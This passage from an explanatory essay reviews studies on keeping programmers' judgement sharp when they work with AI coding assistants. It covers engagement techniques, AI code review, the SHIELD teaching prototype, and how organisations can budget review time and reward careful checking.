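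Six people with unrestricted AI also fixed the bug. They had asked the AI to explain its choices an average of 4.2 times, compared with 0.4 for those who failed. Sankaranarayanan describes them as treating it as a senior partner. Programmers can therefore regard the assistant as a senior colleague without giving up their own judgement, if they ask for its reasons. But these six may have succeeded because they were more curious or more skilled.

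*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of making students engage with generated code. In the most promising one, the AI asked students what the next step should do before it revealed the code for that step. Students who practised this way averaged 58% on later tasks without AI, compared with 32% for students who were just given the code and an explanation. With only about ten students in each group, the difference was not statistically significant. The practice tasks also took about 15 minutes instead of ten.

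In a second study, 42 students used a revised version and became better at judging how well they could code alone. People who misjudge their own ability cannot sensibly compare it with the assistant's when deciding whether to defer. Making students retype generated code took even longer, and one student called it "extremely annoying".

Another option is to let the assistant criticise code but not rewrite it. Oliveira, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning*, describe an AI reviewer that gave student teams comments but no ready-made solutions. In both 2023 and 2024, students made further changes after about a third of the successful reviews. The researchers had no comparison group and counted any later change, so some of these changes may have been unrelated to the AI's comments.

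Professional programmers are unlikely to accept an exam before every change. *Agents That Teach*, published in July 2026, proposes teaching them without interrupting their work. Its prototype, SHIELD, runs beside a coding agent and records what the agent changed, the reasons it gave, the alternatives it considered and how confident it was. SHIELD then queues questions about ideas the programmer may not know. If an answer reveals a gap, SHIELD offers a short lesson and later checks whether the programmer has understood it.

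In the paper's example, an agent fixes a payment system that retries failed messages at regular intervals. The new code waits longer after each failure and varies the delay slightly. SHIELD prompts the developer to explain the main idea behind the change, detects that they only partly understand it and generates a lesson on that idea.

The design follows six principles: lessons should concern the code at hand, draw on the agent's own reasoning, stay out of the developer's way, appear only when worthwhile, suit what the developer already knows, and include a check that the developer has learned something. This avoids much of the annoyance of a compulsory gate, but a busy developer can ignore the queued lessons indefinitely. The agent's stated reasons may also be a justification it produced afterwards rather than the real basis for its choice. The researchers have shown SHIELD to colleagues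 at the consulting company Accenture but have not yet tested whether anyone learns from it.

Regular practice without AI is also only a proposal in programming so far, although researchers have suggested minimum amounts of unaided practice in aviation and medicine. Teams could keep a few old bugs whose causes they know and ask developers to diagnose one each month without AI. Developers would practise the skill they are most likely to need when the assistant fails, and they could check their diagnosis against the known cause.

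These learning remedies are useful even when the assistant's code is perfect. A developer who will have to explain the booking system to the clinic, for example, benefits from understanding it.

### What organisations can change

Most of these remedies take time. The Victoria students who recovered their judgement did so after their deadlines eased, although the teaching improved too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that adding a forcing step while keeping an impossible deadline may leave people less time to think about the cases with the most serious consequences. A manager who wants developers to write down a diagnosis or explain a change therefore has to schedule time for it.

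*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* criticises plans that count how many changes agents can produce but ignore the work of reviewing them. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that developers spend more than six hours a week on code review. If five developers each have six hours a week for review, and a proper review takes half an hour, they can review 60 changes. If agents start producing 120, the developers can spend 15 minutes on each, leave half unread, or decide which ones need the most attention. For example, they could spend 40 minutes on each of the 30 riskiest changes, which takes 20 hours and leaves just under seven minutes for each of the others.

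This plan depends on identifying the risky changes correctly. Changing a button's colour is usually safe, but a small change to how the server stores times may not be. Teams could sort changes by what a fault would damage instead of by length, and delay new work when risky changes accumulate. As assistants improve, teams could spend less time on the safe ones.

Employers also influence whether developers benefit from checking code carefully. In one of the maze studies, over-reliance fell when people could earn more for correct answers, and payment combined with feedback had a similar effect in Shaw and Nave's experiment. A company that judges developers by how much they use AI, or how many changes they merge, rewards them for accepting code quickly. It could instead credit them for finding a serious fault or rejecting a change that nobody understands. The experiments used small payments for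 short tasks, so the effect at work could be quite different.

Holding programmers accountable can encourage care, but only if they have some control. If the booking developer must answer for the server change, they also need enough time to test it, access to someone who knows the clinic, and permission to delay it. Without these, holding the developer accountable does little to prevent faults and mainly gives the company someone to blame.
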